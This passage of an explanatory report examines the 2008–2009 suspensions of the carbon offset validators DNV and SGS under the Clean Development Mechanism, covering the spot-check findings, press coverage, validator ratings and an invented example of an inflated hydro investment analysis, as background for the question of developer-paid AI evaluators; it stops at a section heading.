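# The Suspension of Carbon Offset Validators under the Clean Development Mechanism, and What It Implies for AI Evaluators Paid by Developers

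## What did a carbon offset validator do, and who hired it?

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued carbon credits for emission cuts in developing countries under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Industrialised countries could buy these credits and count them towards their emission targets under the treaty. Before a project could earn credits, a private company had to confirm that the project met the CDM's rules. Later, a private company had to confirm that the promised cuts had happened. These companies were officially called "designated operational entities", but this report uses "validator" for both jobs. The project's developer chose and paid the validator.

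In November 2008 the CDM Executive Board, the UN body that ran the scheme, suspended the Norwegian firm DNV, one of the largest validators, after a spot check. In September 2009 it also suspended the British arm of SGS, an inspection company. The suspensions bear on AI policy because an AI developer that hires an outside organisation to test its models has a similar relationship with its examiner.

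### Why an offset needs an outside check

Each of the scheme's credits, called a certified emission reduction (CER), represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, kept out of the atmosphere. Jessica Green's *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism* puts the 2008 price at between €13 and €16. Avoided emissions can't be measured directly, so they have to be calculated. The developer takes the emissions that would have occurred without the project, called the baseline, subtracts the emissions that did occur, and adjusts for any increase the project caused elsewhere. Governments agreed this method in *Decision 17/CP.7* (2001) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the Kyoto Protocol's parent treaty. They repeated it almost word for word in UNFCCC's *Decision 3/CMP.1* (2005), the version in force in 2008.

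Suppose a factory would have emitted 100,000 tonnes in a year, emits 20,000 after it installs new equipment, and the change adds 5,000 tonnes at another site. The project earns 75,000 credits, worth roughly €1 million to €1.2 million at Green's prices. Meters can measure the 20,000 tonnes, but the 100,000 is a claim about what would have happened without the equipment, and most of the money depends on it. If the owners would have bought the equipment anyway, say because it saved fuel, the true baseline is also 20,000 tonnes and the project deserves no credits.

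The scheme calls this requirement additionality, meaning that the project would not have gone ahead without the credits. The formal definition in the UNFCCC rules is looser. It treats a project as additional if emissions fall below what they would have been "in the absence of the registered CDM project activity". Read literally, this compares a world with the project to a world without it, so a profitable wind farm that needed no credits could pass. In practice, the test was whether the project needed the credits to go ahead. A developer could argue that it did with an investment analysis, a calculation meant to show that the project would not have been financially viable without them.

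The scheme had validators check a project's claimed emission cuts because neither the buyer nor the seller of credits had much reason to do so. A credit counted in full towards the buyer's target whether or not emissions had fallen, and the seller gained from every extra credit. The host country had no emission target under the treaty, so an inflated claim did not conflict with a national limit there. Each credit without a real cut behind it let an industrialised country emit one more tonne with nothing to balance it, which harmed people outside the sale.

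### One project, from design document to credits

The Executive Board supervised the scheme on behalf of the countries that had joined the Kyoto Protocol. Those countries elected its ten members and their alternates at their conference. Seats were divided partly by UN region and partly by whether a country was industrialised. Members served in a personal capacity, and a secretariat of UN staff prepared the cases.

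A project entered the system as a design document, in which the developer described the project, set out a baseline, explained why the project was additional, and gave a plan for monitoring emissions. The developer had to use a calculation method that the Board had approved, and then picked a validator and signed a contract with it. Under the UNFCCC rules, the validator is "selected by project participants" and works "under a contractual arrangement with them". The rules do not mention fees, but *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), a report by the German research institute Öko-Institut for the conservation group WWF, states that project developers and operators contracted and paid the validators, both for the check on the design and for the later check on the results.

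Validation was the check on a project's design. The validator published the design document and took comments for 30 days. It also needed written approval from the governments involved, including the host government's confirmation that the project would help the country towards sustainable development. To test the developer's claims, it had to follow the CDM Executive Board's *Clean Development Mechanism Validation and Verification Manual*, which required it to review the documents, compare them with other sources, check the calculations and, where appropriate, visit the site and interview people who knew the project. The validator could not rely only on evidence from the developer. The Board approved the first version of this manual only in late 2008, at about the time it suspended DNV. Until then, validators had worked from the general rules and a growing number of Board decisions.

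When the validator found a mistake or an unmet rule, it sent the developer a corrective action request. When information was missing or unclear, it sent a clarification request. The developer could then change the project, correct the document or supply better evidence. The validator could recommend the project only after every request was settled. Because the validator worked through problems with its client in this way, a project with a weak first draft could still receive a favourable report.

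Under the 2005 rules, a validator that rejected a project had to explain its reasons to the developer, but it had to report to the Board only on projects it approved. The 2008 manual required validators to send the Board their negative reports as well.

A validator submitted a favourable report to the Board as a request for registration, the formal acceptance of a project into the scheme. The secretariat first checked that the file was complete. This check became a bottleneck, and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2008) put the backlog at 209 cases. Registration then became final automatically eight weeks after the Board received the request, unless a country involved in the project, or at least three Board members, asked for a review. A request for review was the Board's formal challenge to a project that a validator had approved, and the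 Board had to finish the review by its second meeting after the request.

This step relied heavily on the validator, because its opinion became the decision if nobody objected. The secretariat and a group of outside experts called the Registration and Issuance Team helped the Board spot cases to object to, but the Board still considered 1,086 requests for registration or for credits in the year to October 2008, about 80 at each meeting. Schneider and Mohr describe validators as an extended arm of the Board. That is accurate as to their function, but the applicant hired and paid them.

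After the Board registered the project, the developer ran it, collected data under the monitoring plan and wrote a monitoring report. The developer then hired a validator to verify the emission cuts claimed for the project. This had to be a different company from the one that had validated the project, unless the Board approved a request to use the same one. The verifier also worked under a contract with the developer. It could inspect the site, read performance records, test the accuracy of meters and interview staff and local people. It then certified in writing how many tonnes of emissions the project had cut.

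That certificate served as the request for credits. Issuance became final after 15 days, again unless a country involved or three Board members objected. The grounds for a review were narrower at this stage, limited to fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the validator. The registry then distributed the credits, less 2 per cent to help vulnerable developing countries adapt to climate change and a share for the scheme's running costs.

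An error in the baseline was much harder to catch at verification than at validation. The verifying company had to use calculation procedures consistent with the registered design document, so its main task was to establish what the plant had emitted and apply the formula. A developer could choose a single crediting period of up to ten years, or one of up to seven years that it could renew twice. Renewal required a validator to confirm that the baseline was still valid or had been updated. One mistaken judgement on additionality could therefore lead to several rounds of credits, even if every later verification was careful.

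### Who could become a validator

A company needed accreditation from the Board before it could do any of this work. The Board's Accreditation Panel, a group of experts, handled applications and advised the Board on them, and assessment teams did the inspecting. An applicant went through a document review, then an assessment at its offices, and then "witnessing", in which assessors observed it working on a real project. The last stage delayed many applicants. In its 2008 annual report, the Board counted 32 companies that had passed the first two stages, of which 14 were still looking for work that assessors could witness. Smaller firms suffered most, presumably because a company without accreditation had trouble finding clients.

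The accreditation standards, an appendix to the UNFCCC rules, mostly covered how a validator was organised. A validator had to employ enough competent people for the type and volume of its work, keep documented procedures, carry insurance, and have managers who took responsibility for quality. It also had to understand emissions accounting, baselines and the sectors in which it worked. When assessors found that a validator did not meet one of these requirements, they recorded a non-conformity.

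The Board accredited companies by sectoral scope, a broad category of industry, with separate accreditation for validation and for verification. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *List of Sectoral Scopes* has 15 scopes, including energy industries, chemicals, transport, waste, forestry and agriculture. A company might be accredited for some scopes and not others. The first scope, energy industries, includes both renewable and non-renewable sources, so the same accreditation could cover a wind farm and a gas-fired power station, which require quite different knowledge. In 2010, Schneider and Mohr were still recommending that the Board define technical areas, which are narrower fields of expertise, or review the scopes, to make sure that validation teams had the right qualifications.

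By late 2008 a small group of companies was doing this work for a large market. According to UNFCCC's *Further guidance relating to the clean development mechanism*, which the Kyoto countries adopted that December, the scheme had 1,186 registered projects, had issued 202,845,016 credits and had 19 accredited validators. At Green's prices the credits would have been worth around €3 billion. The Board's annual report lists 18 companies accredited for validation and eight for verification, so if all these counts are right, seven held both accreditations. There were about 160 new requests for validation a month, or nearly nine for each company accredited to do it, though the requests were not spread evenly. At the end of 2008 some sectoral scopes had three validators or fewer, according to the CDM Accreditation Panel (2009).

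### What the rules required on impartiality

Under the UNFCCC rules, a validator had to show that neither it nor its subcontractors had any "real or potential conflict of interest" with the developer of a project it checked. The detailed requirements were less strict. Many validators belonged to larger groups, and other parts of a group could help design offset projects or invest in them. The validator then had to declare the group's actual and planned involvement in CDM projects, define its links with the other parts of the group, and show that no conflict existed and that it was managing any risk to its impartiality. The validator's own managers and staff had to stay out of commercial or financial dealings that might sway their judgement.

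In September 2009, the Accreditation Panel reviewed these rules at the Kyoto countries' request and concluded that they allowed validators to take part in identifying, developing and financing projects, provided the validators made sure that this did not affect their checks. The rules were stricter for board members, who could hold no financial interest in any CDM project or validator.

The same rules that banned conflicts of interest also provided for the developer to select the validator and contract with it, so the drafters cannot have considered this arrangement a breach. Yet a fee from the company under examination would ordinarily count as a financial tie that might influence judgement. The drafters aimed the impartiality rules at a validator's other business and did not apply them to its relationship with the client. Showing whether that relationship did any harm would require evidence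 of what validators did in practice.

The Board also collected money from projects, through a registration fee and the share of credits for running costs. Those charges differed from a validator's fee because a developer could take its next project to a different validator but had no alternative to the Board.

The Board had to reconsider each validator's accreditation every three years, and it could order a spot check at any time. If the results warranted it, the Board could review the company's accreditation and, after offering it a hearing, suspend it immediately, subject to a final decision by the Kyoto countries' conference. Projects already registered stayed registered unless the Board found significant deficiencies in the validator's report, in which case it could appoint a second validator to review the work at the suspended company's expense. If the review showed that a project had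 received too many credits, the suspended validator had 30 days to acquire an equal number of tonnes and hand them over for cancellation. The developer that had sold the excess credits and the buyer that had used them owed nothing under this rule.

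## What did the spot checks of DNV and SGS find?

The Board ordered spot checks of DNV in October 2008 and of the British arm of SGS in July 2009. It suspended DNV from 28 November 2008 to 13 February 2009, and SGS from 11 September to 4 December 2009. Each time, an assessment team visited the company's office, examined its procedures and some of its project files, and recorded the non-conformities it found. The teams concentrated on how each company chose, supervised and checked its own staff. Nothing in the Board's published findings suggests that they went back to any project to recalculate its emission cuts, so the suspensions are only limited evidence about the credits.

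### The visit to Oslo

At its meeting in Santiago on 22–24 October 2008, the Board considered statistics on how validators had performed since May. It noted that its available sanctions ranged from informal warning letters to withdrawal of accreditation, and ordered spot checks of two validators. The CDM Executive Board's *Forty-third Meeting Report* (2008) does not name either company, although the Board agreed at the same meeting to publish such names in future. The Board gave no reason for choosing DNV, one of the two, either then or in its later findings. Mistakes by DNV would matter a great deal, because it had validated close to half of all registered projects, and projects it had verified had received over a quarter of all credits issued, according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*.

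Earlier spot checks had led to milder outcomes. In June 2007 the Taipei Times (2007) reported that the Board had ordered three, that all three companies had failed on several grounds, and that the Board had considered suspending one of them. The Board's chairman, Hans Jürgen Stehr, called the matter serious but said it did not require a suspension. In mid-2008 the CDM Executive Board was still following up the corrective actions of another unnamed company after a further spot check. DNV therefore had some reason to expect that the Board would list any problems and give it time to fix them.

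The team visited DNV's Oslo office in early November and recorded five non-conformities. A DNV representative signed the report at the closing meeting. The Accreditation Panel met on 11–13 November, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Proposed Agenda and Annotations* (2008), and sent the Board a recommendation, which DNV also learned about. The Board held a hearing at its next meeting, in Poznań on 26–28 November, where DNV answered questions and handed in a written submission. The Board suspended the company five weeks after ordering the check.

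### The five findings and DNV's answers

The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*, a three-page annex to the report of the Poznań meeting, contains the findings, DNV's replies and the Board's conclusions.

The first non-conformity concerned how DNV decided who was competent to judge which projects. The team found that DNV had not analysed what competence each technical area within a sectoral scope required, and that it assigned experts to teams by scope alone. An expert approved for energy industries could therefore have assessed a type of plant they had never worked on. DNV replied that the existing standards did not make the requirement clear. The Board rejected this, citing an appendix to its list of sectoral scopes, which it interpreted as requiring validators to assess expertise by technical area. It also cited a clause in the UNFCCC rules under which a validator must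 have access to knowledge of the technical aspects of CDM projects.

DNV had a point here, because the clause in the UNFCCC rules is very general. At the Poznań meeting itself, the Accreditation Panel presented a draft of more detailed accreditation requirements, and the Board put off deciding on it. So the Board held DNV to a requirement whose wording it was still working on. But a company that approves cement works and landfill projects should know which of its staff understand each kind of project, even if no regulator tells it to. DNV's defence on the remaining findings was weaker, because most of them concerned things that it had itself set out to do.

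For the fourth non-conformity, the assessors looked at a sample of five projects. DNV had named a sector expert, a specialist in the industry concerned, to the validation team, but the assessors found no written evidence of what these experts had contributed. In three cases DNV had no documented contract review, in which a validator checks that it has the right people available before accepting a job. In three cases (the annex does not make clear whether they were the same three) it had no record of how it had nominated the team. DNV answered that its procedures did not require it to document either step.

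The Board noted that the assessors had found contract reviews for some projects and not for others, and concluded that DNV's procedure was either unclear or not consistently followed. It also concluded that validation work "could not be demonstrated to be based on appropriate sectoral expertise". That finding concerns missing proof and leaves open what the experts did. An expert might have read the whole file and commented by telephone, or might have lent a name and done nothing. The assessors could not tell which from the files, and DNV's own managers probably could not have told either.

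The five projects are enough to show that DNV's record-keeping had failed more than once, but not how often. DNV had validated close to half of the 1,186 projects registered by October 2008, so the team checked fewer than one in a hundred of them. The Board did not explain how the team had selected the five. If it had picked them at random, three missing records out of five would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

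The fifth non-conformity concerned the technical review, the second check inside the company before it approves a file. The team found that DNV had not documented its basis for approving validation and verification work. It found no evidence of a technical review for one validation, and it found that the person who approved one verification was not qualified to do so. DNV promised to define the scope of its technical reviews and stated that, after the assessors' visit, it had sent them evidence of a review. The Board decided that the extra information did not fully settle the matter and that the review process "may not be effectively implemented".

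The unqualified approver is the most serious single item in the annex and one of the least explained. DNV has published no explanation, and the Board has not commented on the case, though its account of the hearing discusses the undocumented approvals and the missing review. The annex does not identify the project or the qualification that the approver lacked. The approver may have known nothing about the industry, or may have known it well and lacked only DNV's internal authorisation for that kind of work.

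The second and third non-conformities help explain how such gaps could last. DNV had not set how often it would audit its own CDM work, had not followed its audit plan, and had not audited all of the hubs, or offices, where it did this work. Internal auditors had found problems at three hubs, and DNV could not show the team enough evidence that anyone had corrected them. In its management review, where senior staff assess whether the company's quality system works, DNV had named no one responsible and set no deadline for most of the agreed actions. It also could not show that it had followed up the decisions of the previous review.

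In the third non-conformity, the team found too little evidence that DNV's management had considered the issues raised in the Board's requests for review. This matters more than the missing audit dates, because those requests were probably the clearest outside sign DNV had that its approvals might be going wrong. DNV offered to prepare and implement a three-year audit plan, and pointed out that after the visit it had sent the assessors its response to the audit of one hub. The Board found that DNV had not sufficiently documented or implemented its audits or its follow-up.

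In public, DNV presented the findings as procedural. According to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*, the company said that they concerned its internal audits, the way it documented the allocation of competence to projects, and "emerging requirements". Its chief executive, Henrik Madsen, accepted that DNV had to improve in some areas but told Reuters that a suspension was "a strong reaction". That complaint has some force for the first non-conformity, but little for DNV's lack of evidence that it had carried out a required technical review.

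### What a suspended validator could still do

The CDM Executive Board suspended DNV with immediate effect on 28 November, according to its *Forty-fourth Meeting Report* (2008), though some press accounts date the suspension to early December. DNV had six months to correct the five non-conformities, and an assessment team would return to check the corrections before the Board lifted the suspension.

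Until then DNV could go on validating and verifying under its existing contracts. It could also finish business that had already reached the Board, which meant answering questions about whether a file was complete, responding to requests for review, and sending in documents that the Board had asked for. It could not do any of the following:

- publish a new project's design document for public comment, the first step of a validation;
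- publish a monitoring report, the first step of a verification;
- request the registration of a project;
- request the issue of credits;
- request the renewal of a project's crediting period;
- request a change to a project's monitoring plan.

The Board suspended SGS the following year on the same terms, and also barred it from submitting requests to deviate from the approved rules or to depart from a project's design document.

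The suspension stopped DNV from submitting new work to the Board but left most of its client relationships intact. In January 2009, a DNV team could still visit a wind farm, inspect the meters and draft a report, but it could not send the Board a request for the credits. EcoSecurities, a carbon credit company that used DNV as one of its validators, had 15 projects in verification and 34 in validation with DNV, according to its *Statement re. DNV Temporary Suspension* (2008), and warned investors only of delays. A DNV spokeswoman told Reuters that the company had not lost any clients because of the suspension.

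The Board did not reopen old cases as part of either suspension. The UNFCCC rules allowed a second validator to review a suspended company's earlier reports, but neither decision called for such a review.

DNV's suspension ended within eleven weeks. On 13 February, the CDM Executive Board lifted it with immediate effect on the Accreditation Panel's recommendation, subject to some monitoring afterwards (*Forty-fifth Meeting Report*, 2009). In Energy Risk's *DNV suspension lifted*, Madsen said that the company had corrected the non-conformities and had taken the findings very seriously. The Board ordered a visit within three months to check whether DNV had fully implemented the corrections and whether they worked.

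### The validator that escaped suspension

The other company that the Board had singled out in Santiago was the Japan Consulting Institute (JCI). A few months earlier, the Board had extended JCI's accreditation for validation to three more scopes, including manufacturing and chemicals. JCI also had non-conformities, and it had its hearing at the same meeting as DNV. It said it had already carried out its corrective actions and provided what the Board called "substantial and detailed evidence". The Board did not suspend JCI, but asked the Accreditation Panel to arrange another visit to verify the corrections. In February 2009, at the meeting where it reinstated DNV, the Board confirmed JCI's accreditation and closed the case.

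"One (company) was suspended and one was not," Martin Hession, who chaired the Accreditation Panel, told Reuters. The Board's report suggests that it suspended DNV and not JCI based largely on how far each company had repaired the failures by the time of the hearing, about three weeks after the visits. JCI brought proof of repairs, while DNV brought some evidence, several promises and an argument about what the rules required.

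It may not be the whole explanation. The Board published DNV's non-conformities but only mentioned JCI's, so JCI's may have been less serious. A validator with few offices could presumably also put its files in order faster than one with CDM work spread over several hubs. But the comparison does show that the Board did not suspend every validator that failed a spot check.

### The visit to Camberley

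The spot check of SGS began when the Board was considering a request for deviation, which a validator had to submit if it wanted the Board to accept a departure from the approved rules. Some of the information in the request did not appear to match what the Board had received earlier about the same project, in two requests for credits and a request to change the monitoring plan. The Board has not published the details. As an invented example, the earlier papers might have described a gas meter as recording continuously, while the request for deviation mentioned months without readings. In that case, the verifier would have given the Board a wrong description at some point.

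According to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions*, the discrepancy raised concerns about the quality of SGS's verification work, but the Board did not believe it had affected the number of credits already issued.

The Board ordered the spot check of SGS at its meeting in Grenada on 14–17 July 2009, and this time the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-eighth Meeting Report* (2009) names the company. SGS also had more chance to respond than the Board describes in its account of the DNV case. It commented on the assessors' report before the Accreditation Panel made its recommendation, and it received the recommendation on 27 August, twelve days before the Board's meeting in Bonn opened.

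The team that visited SGS's office in Camberley, England, recorded six non-conformities. SGS responded with a list of corrections, and the table below shows the findings and corrections side by side.

| No. | What the team found | What SGS told the Board it was changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of an independent technical review of requests to change the monitoring plans of two projects; failure of the technical review to catch one project's inconsistent papers | Revised procedures, new forms and staff briefings for technical review |
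| 2 | Failure of technical reviewers to catch gaps in the draft reports of validation and verification teams | Same changes as for no. 1 |
| 3 | Incomplete use of contract review and of the form for identifying the staff a job would need | Compulsory notice and approval of any change from the staff approved for a job |
| 4 | Little or no evidence of how staff had acquired the competence their roles required; no technical areas identified within some scopes; approval of staff on weak evidence | Technical areas for every scope; compulsory experience outside auditing for experts; reassessment of all staff |
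| 5 | No sign, in the audit reports on lead assessors, that SGS used the shortcomings it found to make improvements | Dedicated staff to follow up improvements; revised checklists |
| 6 | In some cases, poor use of performance appraisals when judging assessors' competence | Objective criteria and a set frequency for appraising every team member |

The press has repeated the fourth finding most often. The team found that SGS approved people for technical areas on the basis of "anecdotal evidences", mainly that they had taken part in earlier validations and verifications, whereas the accreditation standard required working experience. SGS's method was close to circular, because taking part in the work counted as evidence of being qualified to do it. Someone could in principle have become an approved specialist in chemical plants by sitting on enough validation teams, without ever having worked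 in the chemical industry. SGS seems to have accepted the criticism and treated it as more than a filing problem. It made outside experience compulsory for its experts and undertook to reassess the competence of all its staff.

The first two findings go further than anything the Board established about DNV's technical reviews. The Board could say only that DNV's process might not be working, mainly because it lacked documentation. At SGS, the assessors identified specific mistakes that reviewers had missed. The Board itself had noticed inconsistencies between the verification reports, the validation of the revised monitoring plan and the request for deviation, which SGS's reviewers had failed to catch. The assessors also found that reviewers were missing gaps in draft reports more generally, though the Board did not say how many drafts were involved or what the gaps were.

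DNV and SGS had both failed to work out technical areas properly, and both had weak technical reviews and gaps in contract review and in following up their own audits. SGS had less excuse, because the Board had published DNV's list of non-conformities about eight months before it ordered the check on SGS, and had an accreditation standard in force by July 2009. SGS therefore could not easily have claimed that the rules on competence were unclear.

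Between DNV's reinstatement and the order for the SGS spot check, the CDM Executive Board accredited both companies for three years, for validation and verification in all 15 scopes, because they had passed on-site assessments. A few months later, another team found that SGS had no technical areas for some of those scopes and little evidence of how some of its staff had become competent. The earlier assessors had probably either not examined these points closely or judged them more leniently. It seems less likely that SGS had deteriorated sharply within a few months, because the faults lay in its ordinary method of approving people.

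At the hearing in Bonn, SGS gave a presentation and answered questions. The Board recorded no objection by SGS to the findings. SGS said it had already made some of the corrections and aimed to complete the rest by the end of October. The Board noted that the assessors had not yet examined any of the corrections, and on 11 September it suspended SGS until an on-site visit had verified them. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-ninth Meeting Report* (2009), SGS received the same six months as DNV.

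JCI's corrections had also been awaiting verification when the Board let it keep its accreditation, but JCI could claim to have finished making them, and SGS could not. SGS's position at its hearing was closer to DNV's, although SGS conceded more and had a more detailed plan. The Board may also have become stricter between JCI's case and SGS's, or it may have considered SGS's failings worse. Its published reasons do not show which of these explanations apply.

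The suspension lasted twelve weeks. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-first Meeting Report* (2009), the Board ended it on 4 December. It also ordered a follow-up visit focusing particularly on the first and fourth non-conformities, on technical review and staff competence. At the same meeting, the Board ordered spot checks of two more large validators, one of them TÜV SÜD.

### Three claims that the press ran together

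Newspapers and campaigners mixed three claims when they reported the suspensions: that the companies could not document that qualified people had done the work, that the people were in fact unqualified, and that the resulting credits were false. The Board's annexes support these claims to very different degrees.

The evidence for missing documentation is strong in both cases, and the better press reports did not go beyond it. In *UN suspends carbon-trading auditor*, Fortson and Leake (2008) wrote in the *Sunday Times* that DNV had been unable to prove that its agents had properly vetted projects. In *Carbon-trading market hit by UN suspension of clean-energy auditor*, Fortson and Warren (2009) said nearly the same of SGS in the same newspaper. They added that the company could not prove that its staff were qualified, which is a reasonable summary of the fourth finding at SGS. They also reported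 that SGS had already rectified the irregularities, but SGS had told the Board that it was still working on some of them.

There is much less evidence that staff were unqualified. For DNV, the Board recorded one approver who was not qualified for one verification. A *Nature News* report, reproduced in the blog post *Offset disarray* (2008), said that a staff member "was verifying CDM projects without proper qualifications", although the Board had recorded only one such verification. The report then presented the Board's remark about sectoral expertise as a result of this, but the Board had made that remark about a different non-conformity, the missing evidence of the experts' work in the five-project sample.

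With SGS, it is harder to separate poor record-keeping from unqualified staff. The annex does not identify any individual as incompetent, so the statement in *Carbon traders concerned over SGS UK suspension* that SGS stood accused of employing staff who were not properly qualified goes beyond the Board's wording. But SGS had approved people on a basis that the accreditation standard did not accept, so some of them may not have met the standard. Some were no doubt able to do the job, but SGS had no reliable way of showing which ones, as it effectively admitted by promising to reassess everybody.

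The annexes contain no finding that any credit was false. The assessors did not report testing a baseline, an additionality argument or a tonnage, and the Board said it did not think the credits issued were affected in the one project that prompted the SGS check. The press mostly hinted that credits were false without saying so. Both *Sunday Times* articles opened by saying that the suspension called a $100 billion market into question, although the paper itself reported that the CDM supplied only about a fifth of the credits in that market. The Daily Signal, an American conservative outlet, used the SGS case to argue that nobody could audit emission cuts accurately enough to support a market in them. The Board's findings about two companies' internal procedures cannot support a conclusion that broad.

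International Rivers, a group that campaigns against destructive dams, had better material, though it came from outside the spot checks. After DNV's suspension, River Resource Hub's *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended* listed hydropower projects in Mexico, Guatemala and India that DNV had approved, and criticised other dams then in validation that it considered clearly non-additional. River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated* noted that the Board rejected five projects audited by DNV at the same meeting that reinstated it. The rejections are relevant to the quality of DNV's judgement, but they show the Board catching doubtful approvals before any credits were issued. After SGS's suspension, International Rivers' *UN Suspends Another CDM Auditor* argued that the problems with CDM projects were often much more serious than the official reasons for the suspension.

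The *Sunday Times* also suggested overwork, a cause the Board's annexes do not mention. Simon Shaw, the chairman of an investment firm that backed offset projects, told Fortson and Leake that DNV had taken on more work than it could staff. Fortson and Warren reported that much of DNV's workload moved to SGS after DNV's suspension, and that SGS could not cope. The gaps in contract review at both companies fit this account, since a validator should notice during contract review that it has too few people for a job. But a surge of work would not explain why SGS had no technical areas for some scopes, or why it counted attendance as competence.

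The spot checks made no finding on credits, so they do not show that the credits were sound either. If DNV could not show that a cement expert had examined a cement project, the project's baseline might still have been correct, or it might have been wildly inflated. Finding out would have required reopening individual project files and testing the investment figures and baselines that the developers had supplied.

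## How often were validations wrong, and what did a wrong one look like?

The Board reopened project files whenever it challenged a request for registration, which the spot checks did not do. Its decisions show how often it disagreed with a validator that had approved a project. Economists later tested some registered projects against independent data, and the two sources give very different error rates. Between 2008 and 2010 the Board rejected about 7 per cent of the projects that validators had approved, whereas a study of Indian wind farms concluded that more than half of the credits went to wind farms that developers would very likely have built anyway.

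### Grading validators by what the Board did with their projects

The first systematic count was WWF and Öko-Institut's *Rating for Designated Operational Entities Accredited under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2009). Schneider and Mohr updated it in July 2010 with almost the same method. Both cover each project from when a validator approved it and asked the Board to register it.

A project scored 1.0 if the Board registered it automatically and -1.0 if the Board rejected it. A project registered after a request for review scored at most 0.9, minus 0.3 for each round of corrections the Board demanded and another 0.3 if the Board carried out a full review. A validator needed an average of at least 0.94 for an A, while 0.61 to 0.73 was a D and anything below 0.50 was an F. One rejection lowered a validator's average as much as five projects that the Board registered after a single round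 of corrections.

The 2010 rating covered 915 projects from 19 validators. All the projects had requested registration between April 2008 and March 2010 and had received a final decision by then. Schneider and Mohr graded only the five validators with at least 40 decided projects, which were DNV, SGS, the German firms TÜV-Nord and TÜV-Süd, and Bureau Veritas Certification (BVC).

| Validator | 2009 grade | 2010 grade | Suspended by May 2010? |
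|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV-Nord | D | D | No, but the Board had ordered a spot check |
| TÜV-Süd | D | E+ | Yes |
| SGS | E | E+ | Yes |
| DNV | F | E+ | Yes |
| BVC | F | F | No, and no recent spot check |

DNV's F in 2009 was automatic, because WWF and Öko-Institut gave that grade to any validator suspended in the previous six months. The 2010 rating dropped this rule and graded DNV on its projects alone.

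Overall, the share of projects that the Board registered automatically fell from 41 per cent in the first rating to 36 per cent in the second. The share needing corrections rose from 51 to 57 per cent, and the share rejected rose from 6 to 7 per cent. The first rating covered April 2007 to March 2009, so both ratings include the year from April 2008. If the Board decided on similar numbers of projects each year, the share registered automatically must have fallen by about ten percentage points between the first year and the last.

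The grades do not match the suspensions well. The Board rejected 7 per cent of DNV's projects in the second rating, the same share as overall. BVC had the worst score both times, and Schneider and Mohr found it "astonishing" that the Board had not ordered a spot check of BVC. A validator with badly kept files did not necessarily have more projects rejected, although five companies are too few to be sure.

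The gaps between validators were also fairly small by 2010. The Board rejected 5 per cent of TÜV-Nord's projects and 7 per cent of DNV's, a difference of two projects in every 100. The gaps had been wider in 2009, when the Board rejected 2 or 3 per cent of the projects from the two TÜVs and 11 or 12 per cent of those from SGS and BVC. Schneider and Mohr concluded that most of the problems were common to all the validators.

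### Why the Board rejected projects

Schneider and Mohr drew the reasons for rejection from the Board's meeting reports, an analysis by the UN secretariat, and interviews with Board members, UN staff and validators. The Board cited failure to demonstrate additionality in about 80 per cent of rejections. In about 60 per cent, it found that the developer had not properly supported key figures in the investment analysis. The two reasons overlap because developers usually relied on the investment analysis to argue for additionality.

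The secretariat also found that additionality was a primary justification in 92 per cent of the requests for review that raised major issues. *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*, a newsletter article by the campaign group CDM Watch, states that most projects missed automatic registration because of disagreements over additionality. The 92 per cent figure cannot support that statement because it excludes projects that needed only minor corrections.

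A project passes the investment test if its rate of return is below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. The benchmark is the minimum return that an investor in that country and industry would accept. Developers therefore had a reason to make the return without credits look too low, and could do so by understating output or prices, overstating costs, or choosing a high benchmark. Schneider and Mohr's interviewees confirmed that manipulation of investment analyses was a key challenge.

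The clearest cases were hydropower projects in China. Some developers assumed in the investment analysis that the plant would feed 20 to 25 per cent less electricity into the grid than it generated. A hydro plant uses little of its own power, so a gap that large needs another explanation, such as a local grid that cannot take all the electricity in the rainy season. But Schneider and Mohr list these assumptions among those that made a project look less attractive and that the developers could not credibly justify.

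### An invented hydro plant

The following example is invented, but it shows how much a gap of that size matters. A hydro plant costs $100 million to build. It earns $14 million a year from selling electricity, costs $2 million a year to run, and lasts 20 years. Its net income is therefore $12 million a year. The rate of return is the interest rate *r* at which 20 years of that income are worth exactly what the plant cost:

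100 = 12 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−20] ÷ *r*

The plant's return is about 10.3 per cent. If the benchmark is 8 per cent, the plant is a good investment without credits, so it is not additional.

If the developer understates the electricity the plant will sell by 22 per cent, calculated annual sales fall to $10.92 million, net income falls to $8.92 million, and the return drops to about 6.3 per cent. The plant then appears not worth building without credits. About $1.3 million a year from credits would lift the stated return to 8 per cent, and the project would pass, even though the plant would actually return 10.3 per cent without them.

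| What the developer enters | Net income ($m a year) | Building cost ($m) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 12.00 | 100 | 10.3% |
| Output 22% too low | 8.92 | 100 | 6.3% |
| Output 22% too low, then sales raised by 10% as a test | 10.01 | 100 | 7.8% |
| Output 7% too low, running costs 10% too high, building cost 8% too high | 10.82 | 108 | 7.8% |

The third row shows why a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the main inputs to see whether the conclusion holds, may not reveal a wrong input. If the starting figure is far enough from the truth, a 10 per cent adjustment still leaves the return below the benchmark. In the last row, no single input is far from its true value. A validator could find each one within the normal range for such plants and approve a project that should have failed.

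To catch the 22 per cent error, a validator would have had to look beyond the developer's spreadsheet. It could have compared the stated output with the river-flow data in the engineering study, the contract for selling power to the grid, and metered output at similar plants nearby. It could also have asked for the figures the developer had given its bank, which would have included the higher forecast. Such figures often existed, at least in India. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) quotes US diplomatic cables indicating that developers there had to secure credit before they applied to the CDM.

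The error would probably also become clear once the plant was running, because its meters would record about 28 per cent more electricity than the investment analysis assumed. But by then the project was registered, and verification did not repeat the investment test.

### What was missing from the files

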